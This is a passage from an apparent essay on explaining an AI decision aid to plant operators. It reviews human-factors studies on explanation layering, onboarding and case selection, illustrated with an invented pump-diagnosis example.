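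Hoffman and colleagues developed a more careful questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate how strongly they agree that, for example, an explanation has enough detail or lets them judge when to trust the system. In a trial, eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The scale may help a trainer find a poor explanation, but it measures how well people feel they understand. A trainee could strongly agree that she knows when to trust the aid and still have a d′ close to 0.

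People tend to overestimate their own understanding, a tendency that Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they studied it. After learning to use a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question about how each one worked, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. An operator who can find every page of a decision aid's display could easily mistake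 that skill for knowing how the aid works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion of explanatory depth with AI explanations. They ran a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. The explanation was shading that showed how much each detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. After exploring the table, participants wrote their own account of how the AI worked, took a prediction test and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

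| Average self-rating | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, such as which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. So participants had learned something but still got most of the questions wrong. The online group spent less time on the tasks and made larger errors, yet was more confident in its answers.

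Writing an account clearly lowered ratings in the moderated group but hardly lowered them in the online group. Taking the test did not lower them significantly in either group. Ratings fell in both groups once people saw their test results, which is a good reason for trainers to show trainees their results. But trainers who want to measure what the training itself achieved should wait until after the final test to do so.

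These studies do not show whether the explanations helped people predict the AI, because every participant saw them before taking the test. Most participants also knew little about AI, and they judged loans in an invented scenario. A fall in self-ratings is hard to interpret too, because *The Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers them. A trainee who lowers her rating after explaining the aid may have become more modest in general without finding a specific gap in her knowledge.

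Participants in Chromik and colleagues' studies had difficulty partly because they had to build a global understanding from local explanations. One participant decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed the effect of another feature. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists this kind of overgeneralisation among the common ways non-experts misread AI explanations. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites research in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to have an illusory sense of satisfaction.

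An explanation can also seem clear because of what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated information well in the explanations they found easiest, but did poorly on questions about information those explanations had not specified. They found explanations of what would have changed the AI's decision harder to understand, although researchers often praise these for their simplicity. A trainer who tests operators only on what he has told them will miss some of their false beliefs. If he has explained that the aid relies on the flow reading, he should also ask them what it will diagnose when that reading is normal and the pressure is falling.

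## Choosing the layers of explanation and their order

Once the trainer knows what operators get wrong about the aid, he has to decide how much to explain and in what order. A full account of the plant's aid would cover the readings it uses, how it matches them to past faults, every failure mode on the training list and the test results behind each one. A trainee could not absorb all of this in one sitting. The usual solution is to layer the explanation, but people use "layering" to mean different things.

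### What a layer can be

Layers can differ in detail. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes six levels of detail that McDermott and Folds proposed for military command systems. Someone reading about a past mission starts with the main outcome, which takes about 10 seconds to read, and can continue through causes and measurements to a complete record that takes more than an hour. Each level repeats the one before and adds to it. The idea comes from construal level theory, the theory that people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in detail.

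Layers can also differ in subject. In a 2014 report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. It builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives her surroundings, understands them and projects what will happen next. An interface that follows the model gives the operator three corresponding levels of information about an automated agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcomes it predicts, with their uncertainty. Slides published by the National Academies phrase the levels as questions about what the agent is trying to achieve, why, and what the operator should expect.

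A higher SAT level is not necessarily more detailed. Level 3 may be a single line, and an operator may want it without reading the reasoning. The model also does not require a sequence, since a display can show all three levels together. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises simulation experiments in which operators performed better as agents became more transparent. Those experiments, like the one by Mercado and colleagues, support giving operators more information, but they do not support any particular order.

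The model also needs some adapting for the plant. Chen and colleagues had in mind agents that carry out plans, such as software that directs a group of unmanned vehicles. The plant's aid has no plan, so its level 3 has to predict what will happen in the plant, such as which reading should change next if the pump is failing. This is useful to an operator because she can check it.

Finally, a layer can stay hidden until a person chooses to open it, which interface designers call progressive disclosure. The Decision Lab's *Progressive Disclosure* quotes Jakob Nielsen's version, in which people see the basics first and can reach the expert features once they understand the basics. Most software lets anyone open those features at any time, without checking what they understand. A training course can hold back each layer until the trainee has passed a test on the previous one.

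### Four layers for a pump diagnosis

Venditti and colleagues show how a design team might combine these ideas. They adapted the six levels for an aid in the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. The aid suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. They studied when controllers need information, chose the facts that matter, sorted them into levels, and then dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary.

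Four levels remained. An overview of the expected traffic takes less than five seconds to read. Hovering over an aircraft's number brings up the main reason for its place in the queue, which takes less than ten seconds to read. A click opens the data behind a change, for up to a minute of reading, and a log of all the changes is available after the shift for debriefing and training. The explanations are terse, and the standard reason for an aircraft's place is just the time the aid expects it to use the runway. The paper presents a worked design but no evidence that the levels improve understanding, because the team had tried only rough prototypes on controllers when they published.

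The plant's trainer and the aid's developer could do something similar. The wording and times below are invented.

| Layer | Example | Reading time | When the operator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the aid has found | "Feed pump failing. Flow sensor not checked." | 3 seconds | With every pump diagnosis |
| 2. Why, and when to doubt it | "Flow has fallen but heater power has not. Late in a long run, with normal pressure downstream, almost half of these diagnoses are wrong. Make your own diagnosis and ask for a sensor check." | 15 seconds | When she points at the diagnosis |
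| 3. What to expect next | "If the pump is failing, downstream pressure should fall within 20 minutes. If it holds steady, suspect the sensor." A pressure chart follows. | 1 minute | When she clicks on the diagnosis |
| 4. How the aid works in general | "The aid names the past fault that best matches current readings. It has no category for a clogged heater." The full list of failure modes follows. | 5 minutes | In training and after a shift |

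The order of the layers on the screen suits an operator who is looking at a diagnosis. It does not help with omission errors, because there is then no diagnosis to click on, and the warning about clogged heaters is in layer 4. The trainer therefore has to teach layer 4 before the operator starts live work, even though it is the deepest layer on the screen.

### What an early layer can leave out

A writer can shorten an explanation by leaving things out or by simplifying them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, treat these as separate choices. An explanation is sound to the extent that it describes the system accurately, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. "The aid uses the flow reading" is sound but incomplete. A list of every reading with a made-up alarm limit for each would be more complete but unsound, because the aid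 doesn't use alarm limits.

The researchers gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs chosen by a working music recommender, along with explanations on paper. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs with a set of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. One group received highly sound and complete explanations, including a sample of the real trees and a flow chart of the whole process. The other groups' explanations were less sound, less complete or somewhat less of both. The least sound version gave a single feature as the whole reason for choosing a song. After each song, participants said why they thought the system had chosen it, and the researchers scored their mental models by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

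Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The group with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. Sound explanations took effort to understand. People who received them expressed uncertainty or wanted more details an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 for the others, and they looked at the flow chart only about half as often as people with the least sound version.

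The complete but unsound explanations produced the second-highest average score, and participants found them the most worth the effort. But these participants also trusted their explanations least. One participant could not see why loudness kept appearing on the sheet. Kulesza and colleagues still advise designers who have to simplify to give up soundness before completeness.

The study had four or five people in each group, so it can suggest ideas but not settle much. I would not follow that last piece of advice in a control room.

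A false statement about when the aid fails is more serious than one about a playlist, because an operator may act on it. The finding about completeness is more useful to the plant. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had a complete list of its inputs. Operators will probably make similar assumptions about a decision aid, which is why layer 1 includes a statement that the flow sensor has not been checked.

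People may cope with more detail when a person teaches it to them. In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) used a human instructor instead of automated explanations. According to the 2013 paper, participants grasped many of the recommender's subtleties and controlled it better as their mental models improved.

### How much novices and experts can use

Layering is also supposed to let the amount of explanation change as a person gains expertise. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) studied novices and experts who each built a house with a robot in the game Minecraft. The robot used one small decision tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. People saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's conclusion, or the trees with the active branches highlighted.

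In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each kind of explanation, and the researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask questions. The phrase and the trees both helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees helped them predict what it would do.

In the other experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, as fast as they could. The researchers later divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly each had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the phrase than with the trees or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and those who saw explanations of both the robot's guess and its action were slower than those who saw only the action. So the trees, which were the best explanation for prediction, did not help people who had to read them while working, although each tree had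 only four possible endings.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the explanations only distracted the experts, who already knew roughly what a cooperative robot would do. But the experiment measured speed and did not require participants to catch bad advice from the robot. An explanation that slows an expert during normal operation could still be worth having when a sensor drifts.

The experts also knew Minecraft well but had never worked with this robot. An operator with ten years in the plant is in the same position when a new aid arrives. The trainer should still explain the aid to her, since experience did not help the airline pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study explain unexpected automation behaviour.

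*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 experts, who had worked as controllers for an average of 15 years, with 10 students near the end of their training. Everyone used two displays of an algorithm's proposals for keeping aircraft apart. The plain display showed the proposed routes and the instructions to give. The other added a heatmap, with green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another. A controller could use the heatmap to see why the algorithm had not proposed a different turn.

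Recordings of brain activity indicated that the heatmap slightly lowered mental workload for both experts and students. In interviews, students generally liked the heatmap, but experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heatmap would hide critical information. Participants thought the heatmap was more valuable for training and planning than for live control. They also favoured tools they could call up on demand in complex situations, which would address the experts' complaint about clutter.

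It is hard to know whether to believe the recordings or the experts. The study was small, and a display can lower people's workload while hiding information they need. Cartocci and colleagues did not test whether the heatmap helped anyone understand the algorithm or reject a bad proposal.

### Layers that nobody opens

An explanation available on request helps only the people who request it. In Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 study, participants consulted the sheet about the current song for almost every song, but rarely looked at the flow chart of the whole process. Yet half of those who referred to the flow chart described the process correctly, a better rate than for any other explanation. The researchers suggest letting people start from a concrete case and "drill up" to the general account. They also note that only the song sheet changed during the session, so people may have seen no reason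 to look at the flow chart again.

Plant operators may have even less reason to look at explanations. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which people who could not directly control a system's reasoning had very little interest in any explanation of it. Operators can override the plant's aid but cannot change how it makes its diagnoses.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) compared explanations that were already displayed, explanations that appeared at the press of a button, and no explanations. In their pilot study, 263 participants without medical training made decisions in written triage scenarios, then rated their trust in an AI that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario.

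The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference in the odds of a higher trust rating. When the AI had made the opposite choice, displaying the explanation instead of putting it behind a button gave a ratio of 0.94 (p = 0.82), and removing the explanation gave 0.64 (p = 0.10). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the button could still be harmful. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.63 for the first ratio, so a sizeable effect in either direction is possible.

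Agreement with the AI mattered more, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (p = 0.02). Smith and colleagues' estimates do not support their claim that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The relevant interactions are not significant, and the estimated effect of removing the explanation was smaller when the AI agreed with the participant (an odds ratio of about 0.90) than when it disagreed (0.64).

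The pilot reports trust but not how many people pressed the button. Most of them may have pressed it, or they may have found it reassuring just to have one. In any case, trust would not be enough for the plant's trainer, because an explanation that raises trust can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

The figures invented for the plant show how much accuracy could be lost when an operator leaves a layer unopened. Suppose the warning in layer 2 identifies every drift case without false alarms, but the operator opens that layer only one time in five. She then makes her own diagnosis in 20% of drift cases and follows the aid in the rest, so she is right in 59% of drift cases. Her overall accuracy is 86%, only one point better than if she always followed the aid. If the warning were in layer 1, she would see it every time and her accuracy would be 90%. A warning that changes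 what the operator should do therefore belongs in layer 1, and later layers can give the reasons for it.

### Simplifications that stick

Even people who read the first layer may form the wrong idea from it. The risk is clearest in *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), which introduced the technique to AI explanations. It describes a web page called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version had only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word according to the mood the program associated with it. Both versions used the same model, whose ratings were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

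In the first study, 100 people tried both versions, half starting with each. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested the colours were distracting and undermined the simple rules they had worked out for how the meter behaved. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker proposed starting with simplified feedback that hides potential errors, so that people can form working rules before they see the details.

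Hiding errors may be harmless in a mood meter, since the writer knows how she feels and can tell when the rating is wrong, but an operator often can't tell when a pump diagnosis is wrong. If the simplified version hides the aid's errors for an operator's first two weeks, she will learn that the aid is reliable and may go on believing it. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of a system that predicted whether office workers were available. When the system's behaviour contradicted people's ideas about it, they often tried to fit the evidence into their existing mental model. Similarly, an operator who has learned that low flow means a failing pump might see a healthy pump after a false diagnosis and decide that it had recovered.

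The trainer can simplify how the aid works, but he should not leave out its failures. On the first day, he might say that the aid compares readings with past faults and that its pump diagnoses are doubtful late in a long run. He should not begin with "the aid detects pump faults" and save the exceptions for the second week.

Early training is also when people are most likely to want the other layers. Springer and Whittaker (2020) added two studies in a journal article also titled *Progressive Disclosure*. They found that people were more likely to consult explanations, and gained more insight from them, while they were working out how the system operated. This favours going through all four layers with trainees during onboarding, starting from a single pump diagnosis, instead of leaving them to explore the layers later on shift.

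### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a staged sequence with the same content given all at once. Kulesza et al. and Paleja et al. varied the content of the explanations, and Springer and Whittaker compared two kinds of feedback. The triage pilot came closest, because one group had to press a button to see explanations that were always displayed to the other group, but it had only one layer and did not test understanding. The evidence that layering improves an operator's mental model is therefore indirect. It is mainly that people have limited attention for explanations and that novices and experts can use different amounts.

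In a fairly simple direct test, one group of trainees would receive the four layers over several sessions, and another would receive the same text on a single sheet, with the same total study time. Both groups would then judge the same mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. The single sheet might work just as well, since Kulesza and colleagues' participants learned most from the fullest explanations, which were all available to them from the start.

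## Explaining the aid before first use

Suppose the plant's operators will start using the aid in a month, and the trainer must decide how to use his four layers of explanation before then. The operators could read a document, work through a tutorial, or spend half an hour with the aid on a simulator. He could also say little about the aid and teach them more about the readings it relies on. Researchers have tried all of these, though mostly with students and online volunteers instead of operators.

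### Reading about the aid or trying it

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used a surveillance game to compare a document with a practice round. The player flew one aircraft and a computer agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to find out which targets on a map were hostile and what weapons those targets had. Either aircraft could identify a target from a safe distance, but had to fly within a weapon's range to identify the weapon. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give the agent the dangerous work. Players could leave the agent in automatic mode, tell it what to look for and where, or steer it themselves.

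Sixty people took part, 20 in each of three groups. One group read a six-page document about how the agent planned its path and made decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, and its technical details. Another flew a practice round with the agent and nothing at stake. The control group learned only that the agent would help them search and how to give it commands. The control group and the group that read the document also had a practice round, but without the agent. Everyone then played four scored rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in particular situations.

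| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on whether it prefers a near target or a distant cluster | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct on whether it makes detours on the way to an assigned area | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Correct on whether it favours an area with six more targets than the others | 45% | 47% | 30% |
| Average mission score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
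| Standard deviation of mission scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |

The difference in quiz scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), and the mission scores were almost the same. But the quiz was a poor test of the training. If all three questions had two possible answers, as the published example did, a player who guessed would average 1.5, which is what the control group scored. The researchers also gave the quiz after the last round, when even the control group had spent 16 minutes with the agent, so it cannot show what people knew when they started.

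The way people played is more informative. In the first two rounds, the readers and the practice group were more likely than the control group to send the agent after weapons. The control group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds, so preparation seems to have saved players a few minutes of working it out themselves. It could save an operator in the plant months, because the flow sensor drifts only towards the end of a long run.

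The document and the practice round also led to different habits. The practice group used automatic mode more, especially early on, and eight of them said in interviews that it was effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people who had not practised with the agent said they avoided automatic mode because they didn't understand it and would not risk experimenting in a scored round. The group that read the document steered the agent themselves more often than the others did.

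Many readers also became cautious, leaving all the weapons to the agent and keeping their own aircraft out of danger. This typically earned about 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. Players could score more by finishing early, and one earned a bonus of 1,260 points by finishing with 84 seconds left. But the agent could not identify every weapon in time by itself, so players had to take some of the risk to finish early. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document led people to stick to a safe strategy and kept many of them from scoring higher.

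That judgment of the document may be too harsh. Many players who took the risk lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early, and the readers' average was no worse than anyone else's. Their scores also varied least, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). A plant manager might be satisfied with operators who reliably score 1,300. A trainer should worry about a different kind of caution, in which an operator reads about the aid's failures and starts to reject its correct diagnoses. The game could not test this because the agent followed fixed rules and carried out its own actions instead of giving advice. The players were also unlike most control room crews. They were between 18 and 39, and 55 of the 60 had at some time played video games for more than five hours a week.

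Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, avoided the problem with the quiz by testing people's beliefs before they drove. Participants in a driving simulator received basic information, an owner's manual or an interactive tutorial. The simulated car had a lower level of automation, which the driver had to supervise constantly, and a higher level, which did more by itself but only within certain limits of speed, road section and lane position. Participants given the manual read it in their own way. The tutorial took participants through seven questions about switching between levels and included some misleading information.

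The manual and the tutorial both taught people about the speed limit. On a scale that ran up to 7, agreement that the higher level had this limit averaged 4.0 with basic information, 6.3 with the manual and 6.1 with the tutorial. People with only basic information also tended to believe, wrongly, that the limit applied to the lower level (5.0), and agreement with this was only about 2.6 with either the manual or the tutorial. But people who took the tutorial were more inclined than the others to think that lane position mattered at the lower level too (5.0, compared with 3.8 for basic information and 3.9 for the manual). The tutorial may have led them to apply a real limit of the higher level to the lower one by mistake.

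An experimenter then rated how well each person changed levels, from 1 for no problem to 5 for needing help.

| Change of level | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no automation to the lower level | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| From no automation to the higher level | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| From the lower level to the higher | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| From the higher level back to the lower | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

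Neither method was better overall. The ratings have wide confidence intervals, and their spacing suggests only about eight drivers per group, so the difference between the manual and the tutorial may not replicate. The last row is the most relevant to decision aids, because a driver who steps back down takes over some of the car's work, much as an operator does when she overrides a diagnosis. Neither form of education helped with that, although the tutorial included a question on it.

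*What and how to tell beforehand* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2020), a later simulator study, again found that users educated about the system beforehand developed more accurate mental models. The kind of education affected how well they performed at first but not how satisfied they were with the interface, so asking drivers how much they liked the system would have missed the difference.

### What is worth explaining

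Most of what the developer knows about the aid will not fit into any briefing. In interviews after the surveillance game, 23 people said it was useful to know how the agent made decisions, particularly how it planned its path and chose targets, because this helped them anticipate its actions. Thirteen mentioned its strengths and weaknesses, which helped them decide what work to give it. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during play.

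People with a background in AI wanted more technical detail, but it is not clear that they would have benefited from it. Among participants who had read the document or practised with the agent, those with an AI background averaged 1.45 on the quiz, while the others averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that those with an AI background expected the agent to behave like other systems they knew. The study had few participants and quiz questions, so this is only weak evidence, but a trainer should still include the plant's engineers in the briefing.

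An older experiment gives a better rule for choosing among technical facts. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, proposed that knowing how a device works helps people only if they can use that knowledge to infer how to operate it. They pointed out that almost anyone can make an overseas phone call without understanding the telephone system. To test the idea, they gave 40 people a panel of switches, buttons and lights, and asked them to make one of the lights flash. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

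Half of the participants first learned that the panel fired a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*. Power flowed through a booster into two energy stores, and a selector connected one of the stores to the weapon. These participants studied a diagram of the system and had to pass a test on it before they learned the procedures. The other half learned the procedures by rote.

The group with the diagram learned faster, remembered the procedures better after a week and carried them out faster. The typical improvement was about 20%. They also found shortcuts far more often. For example, the procedure they had learned for a failed booster took seven steps, including a pointless attempt to fire. Someone who knew that all the power passed through the booster could see from its unlit indicator that firing was impossible, and could report the fault and shut down in four steps. In a second experiment,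 people had to work out the procedures themselves. Those with the diagram reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time, while the others mostly used trial and error.

The explanation that produced these gains was shallow as well as fictional. Participants learned where the power went and which light showed that it had arrived, but not how a booster works. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that a system's overall function and general principles were not important, because the benefit came from inferring the exact procedures.

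The plant's trainer can apply the same test to each sentence of his briefing. "The aid reads flow from a single sensor and does not check it" passes, because an operator can infer that a false reading will produce a false diagnosis and that she should compare the flow with another reading. "The aid uses a nearest-match algorithm" fails, because knowing it does not let her do anything differently. The longer video in Rismani and colleagues' study of a writing assistant may have failed for the same reason.

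However, unlike the panel, an aid that has learned from data may not always behave as its diagram predicts. An operator could not deduce from any diagram that the aid has trouble with a certain kind of start-up. Someone has to find that out from test results and tell her. Cabrera and colleagues tested short statements of this kind, called behavior descriptions, but showed them on the screen beside the cases they described, so people did not have to remember them or recognise when they applied. The researchers suggest that such descriptions could appear only in training or during the first few uses, but they did not test this, and it would probably work less well.

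Some people needed time to learn how to use the warnings, even though they could see them. In the fake-review task, people with descriptions started out about as accurate as those who saw only the AI's answers, then gained roughly 0.6 percentage points with each review. In the bird task, where it was clearer what to do about a warning, people with descriptions were more accurate from the start. These results come from exploratory analyses.

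The descriptions may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI when there was no warning. For ordinary reviews, the AI's answers alone raised accuracy by 3 to 24 percentage points over unaided work, and answers with descriptions raised it by 10 to 31 points. Those ranges overlap heavily, and the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two groups that had the AI. Still, the idea is plausible, and it suggests that trainers could reduce excessive caution by saying precisely when the aid fails, since this also tells operators when they can expect it to be right.

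### Teaching the task instead of the aid

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) gave people more information about the task but did not explain the aid. Their participants decided online whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw three screens showing satellite positions, dust storm locations and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere, and judged whether conditions were safe. The others skipped this step. Everyone then looked at six charts of a proposed landing path, made a decision, saw the computer's recommendation and decided again.

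In the first experiment, with 90 people, the computer was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people with the extra screens agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people without them. After seeing it, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time. The screens improved people's own judgement but not their final decisions, which is unsurprising because people in every group could correct their mistakes by following the computer's recommendation.

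The second experiment, with another 90 people, is closer to the plant's problem. The computer was right only 60% of the time, and participants had to discover for themselves in which kind of weather it failed. Those with more information about conditions accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but they still accepted roughly 40% of them.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context improved people's mental models of the computer, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The weather determined when the computer failed, and only people with the extra screens could see the weather, so the others had no way to learn the error boundary. After judging the conditions, people with the screens also saw the computer's assessment of whether those conditions were safe, which was always correct, even in the second experiment. They may have rejected bad recommendations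 partly because they had just seen this correct assessment.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared task context with a local explanation. The explanation was one sentence that cited two or three of the charts to support the recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. People made the correct final decision about 70% of the time with neither, and about 80% of the time with context, an explanation or both. Those who had only the explanation were slightly more likely to change their minds to match the computer's recommendation.

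The evidence for that last difference is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a p-value far below 0.0001 for the effect of the type of help on changes of mind, but the F statistic it reports (3.47, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02. The researchers also did not randomly assign people among all four groups, because the groups with context alone and with no help came from the earlier experiment. They say that context helped people pinpoint when the computer failed, but they list no measure in which people had to name those conditions.

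The advice for the plant is still sound, because an operator who knows that a failing pump should lower the downstream pressure can check a pump diagnosis without knowing anything about the aid. But she needs to see the pressure on her screen when she does. Participants in the Mars studies saw the conditions in every trial, so the results do not support teaching context once in a classroom and leaving it off the display.

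### A first briefing for the pump aid

For the plant, all of this fits on one page, which could read as follows. (The figures are the invented ones from the aid's test results.)

> The aid compares plant readings with records of past faults and names the closest match. It reads flow from one sensor and does not check whether that sensor is working properly. Late in a long run, deposits can make the sensor read low. If flow is low but pressure downstream of the pump is normal, almost half of the aid's pump diagnoses are wrong, so make your own diagnosis and ask for a sensor check. When the sensor is working properly, about 19 diagnoses in 20 are right. If flow and pressure have fallen together, the pump may well be failing. The aid gives no alert for a clogged heater, so if the outlet temperature falls slowly over an hour, check the heater yourself.

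The page leaves out the matching formula and the confusion between worn bearings and worn impellers, because neither would change what an operator does. It includes the aid's good record when the sensor is working, to discourage operators from overriding every pump diagnosis. The full list of failure modes can stay in the fourth layer, for the trainer to work through with the class.

After reading the page, trainees should answer a few questions about it, as Kieras and Bovair's participants did about their diagram. The questions should check whether trainees apply the aid's limits too widely, which seems to have been the problem with the driving tutorial. For example, a trainee who has learned to doubt pump diagnoses late in a run might start to doubt valve diagnoses too. Trainees should then have time to try the aid on a simulator when nothing is at stake, including setting a diagnosis aside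 and calling for a sensor check. Bowers and colleagues recommend a similar combination of documents, structured practice and free experimentation, although none of their groups received all three.

A trainee who scores well on those questions may still not be ready for live work. Eight of the 20 people who read about the surveillance agent said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the information, even though they had only one agent and a simple game to think about. The plant operator has to notice an ordinary-looking combination of readings while busy with something else. She can learn the rule from a page, but she will need practice on individual cases to recognise the combination in time.

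The briefing is also limited by what the developer has found. If the aid has a failure mode that never appeared in 2,000 test cases, the trainer cannot warn operators about it, and a page written with confidence may make them less likely to suspect it. The trainer can at least date the page and tell operators how to report a diagnosis that doesn't fit. Operators' beliefs will also change after the briefing, since people keep revising their ideas about automation over weeks of use, as drivers do with their cars. An operator whose first 40 pump diagnoses are all correct may decide that the warning about the sensor was out of date.

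## Teaching with selected cases and recorded runs

After the briefing, trainees can practise on past cases, but the plant has 2,000, far more than a class can work through. The trainer could use an algorithm to pick the few that would teach the most. He could also play back whole production runs and have trainees study what the aid did and why. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly with crowd workers and video-game players.

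### Choosing cases by what the trainee already believes

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, calculate which cases to show a trainee. They start from her present rule for relying on the AI, which they call her prior. For example, she may use the AI's answer whenever she is unsure of her own. They assume that when a new case closely resembles some she has studied, she applies their lessons, giving more weight to the closest ones, and that she uses her prior when it resembles none of them.

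Suppose a pump diagnosis resembles three cases from training, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The first taught her to override the aid and the other two taught her to follow it. The weight in favour of overriding is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.45

so she follows the aid, although the closest case pointed the other way.

For every past case, the algorithm takes the right answer, the aid's answer and an estimate of how often the trainee would be right without the aid. It calculates how many errors she would make across all the cases after studying each one, and picks the case that would remove the most errors. It then repeats the search, assuming she has learned from the first case.

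Under the invented figures for the plant, a trainee who always follows the aid should start with a drift case. If that case teaches her to make her own diagnosis in all 500 drift cases, she will get 375 of them right instead of 275. A trainee who always overrides the aid should start with an ordinary case, in which the sensor is healthy. If she learns to follow the aid in all 1,500 ordinary cases, she will get 1,425 of them right instead of 1,125.

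The algorithm also sets how widely each lesson applies by drawing a region of similar cases around it. In the strictest version, every case in a region must call for the same decision. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this version achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the same number of cases, if trainees learn as assumed. The plant could not use this version for sensor drift because the aid is right in 55% of drift cases, so the best decision varies from case to case. The trainer would have to accept a less consistent region.

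Each lesson has four steps. The trainee first answers the question herself or leaves it to the AI. She then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on the AI. Next, she sees two cases that call for opposite decisions, one just inside the region and one just outside it. In the plant, the first could be a late-run case with low flow and normal pressure, and the second a case where flow and pressure fell together. Finally, she writes down what kind of case this is and what to do about it.

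The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated trainees who learned exactly as assumed. On an image-sorting task, four chosen cases raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, out of a best possible 97.9%. Eight random cases raised it to 95.3%, so a trainer with time for eight could pick them at random and do almost as well as with the four chosen ones.

In another simulation, trainees relied too much on the AI. Without teaching, their accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below the best possible. Teaching them with thirty chosen cases cut the gap to 6.4 points, or to 6.9 if the algorithm was not given their prior. If it was not given information about where they were accurate without the AI, the gap was still 13.5 points. The plant's trainer should therefore have trainees diagnose some cases without the aid before he chooses any lessons.

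### The lessons that people wrote

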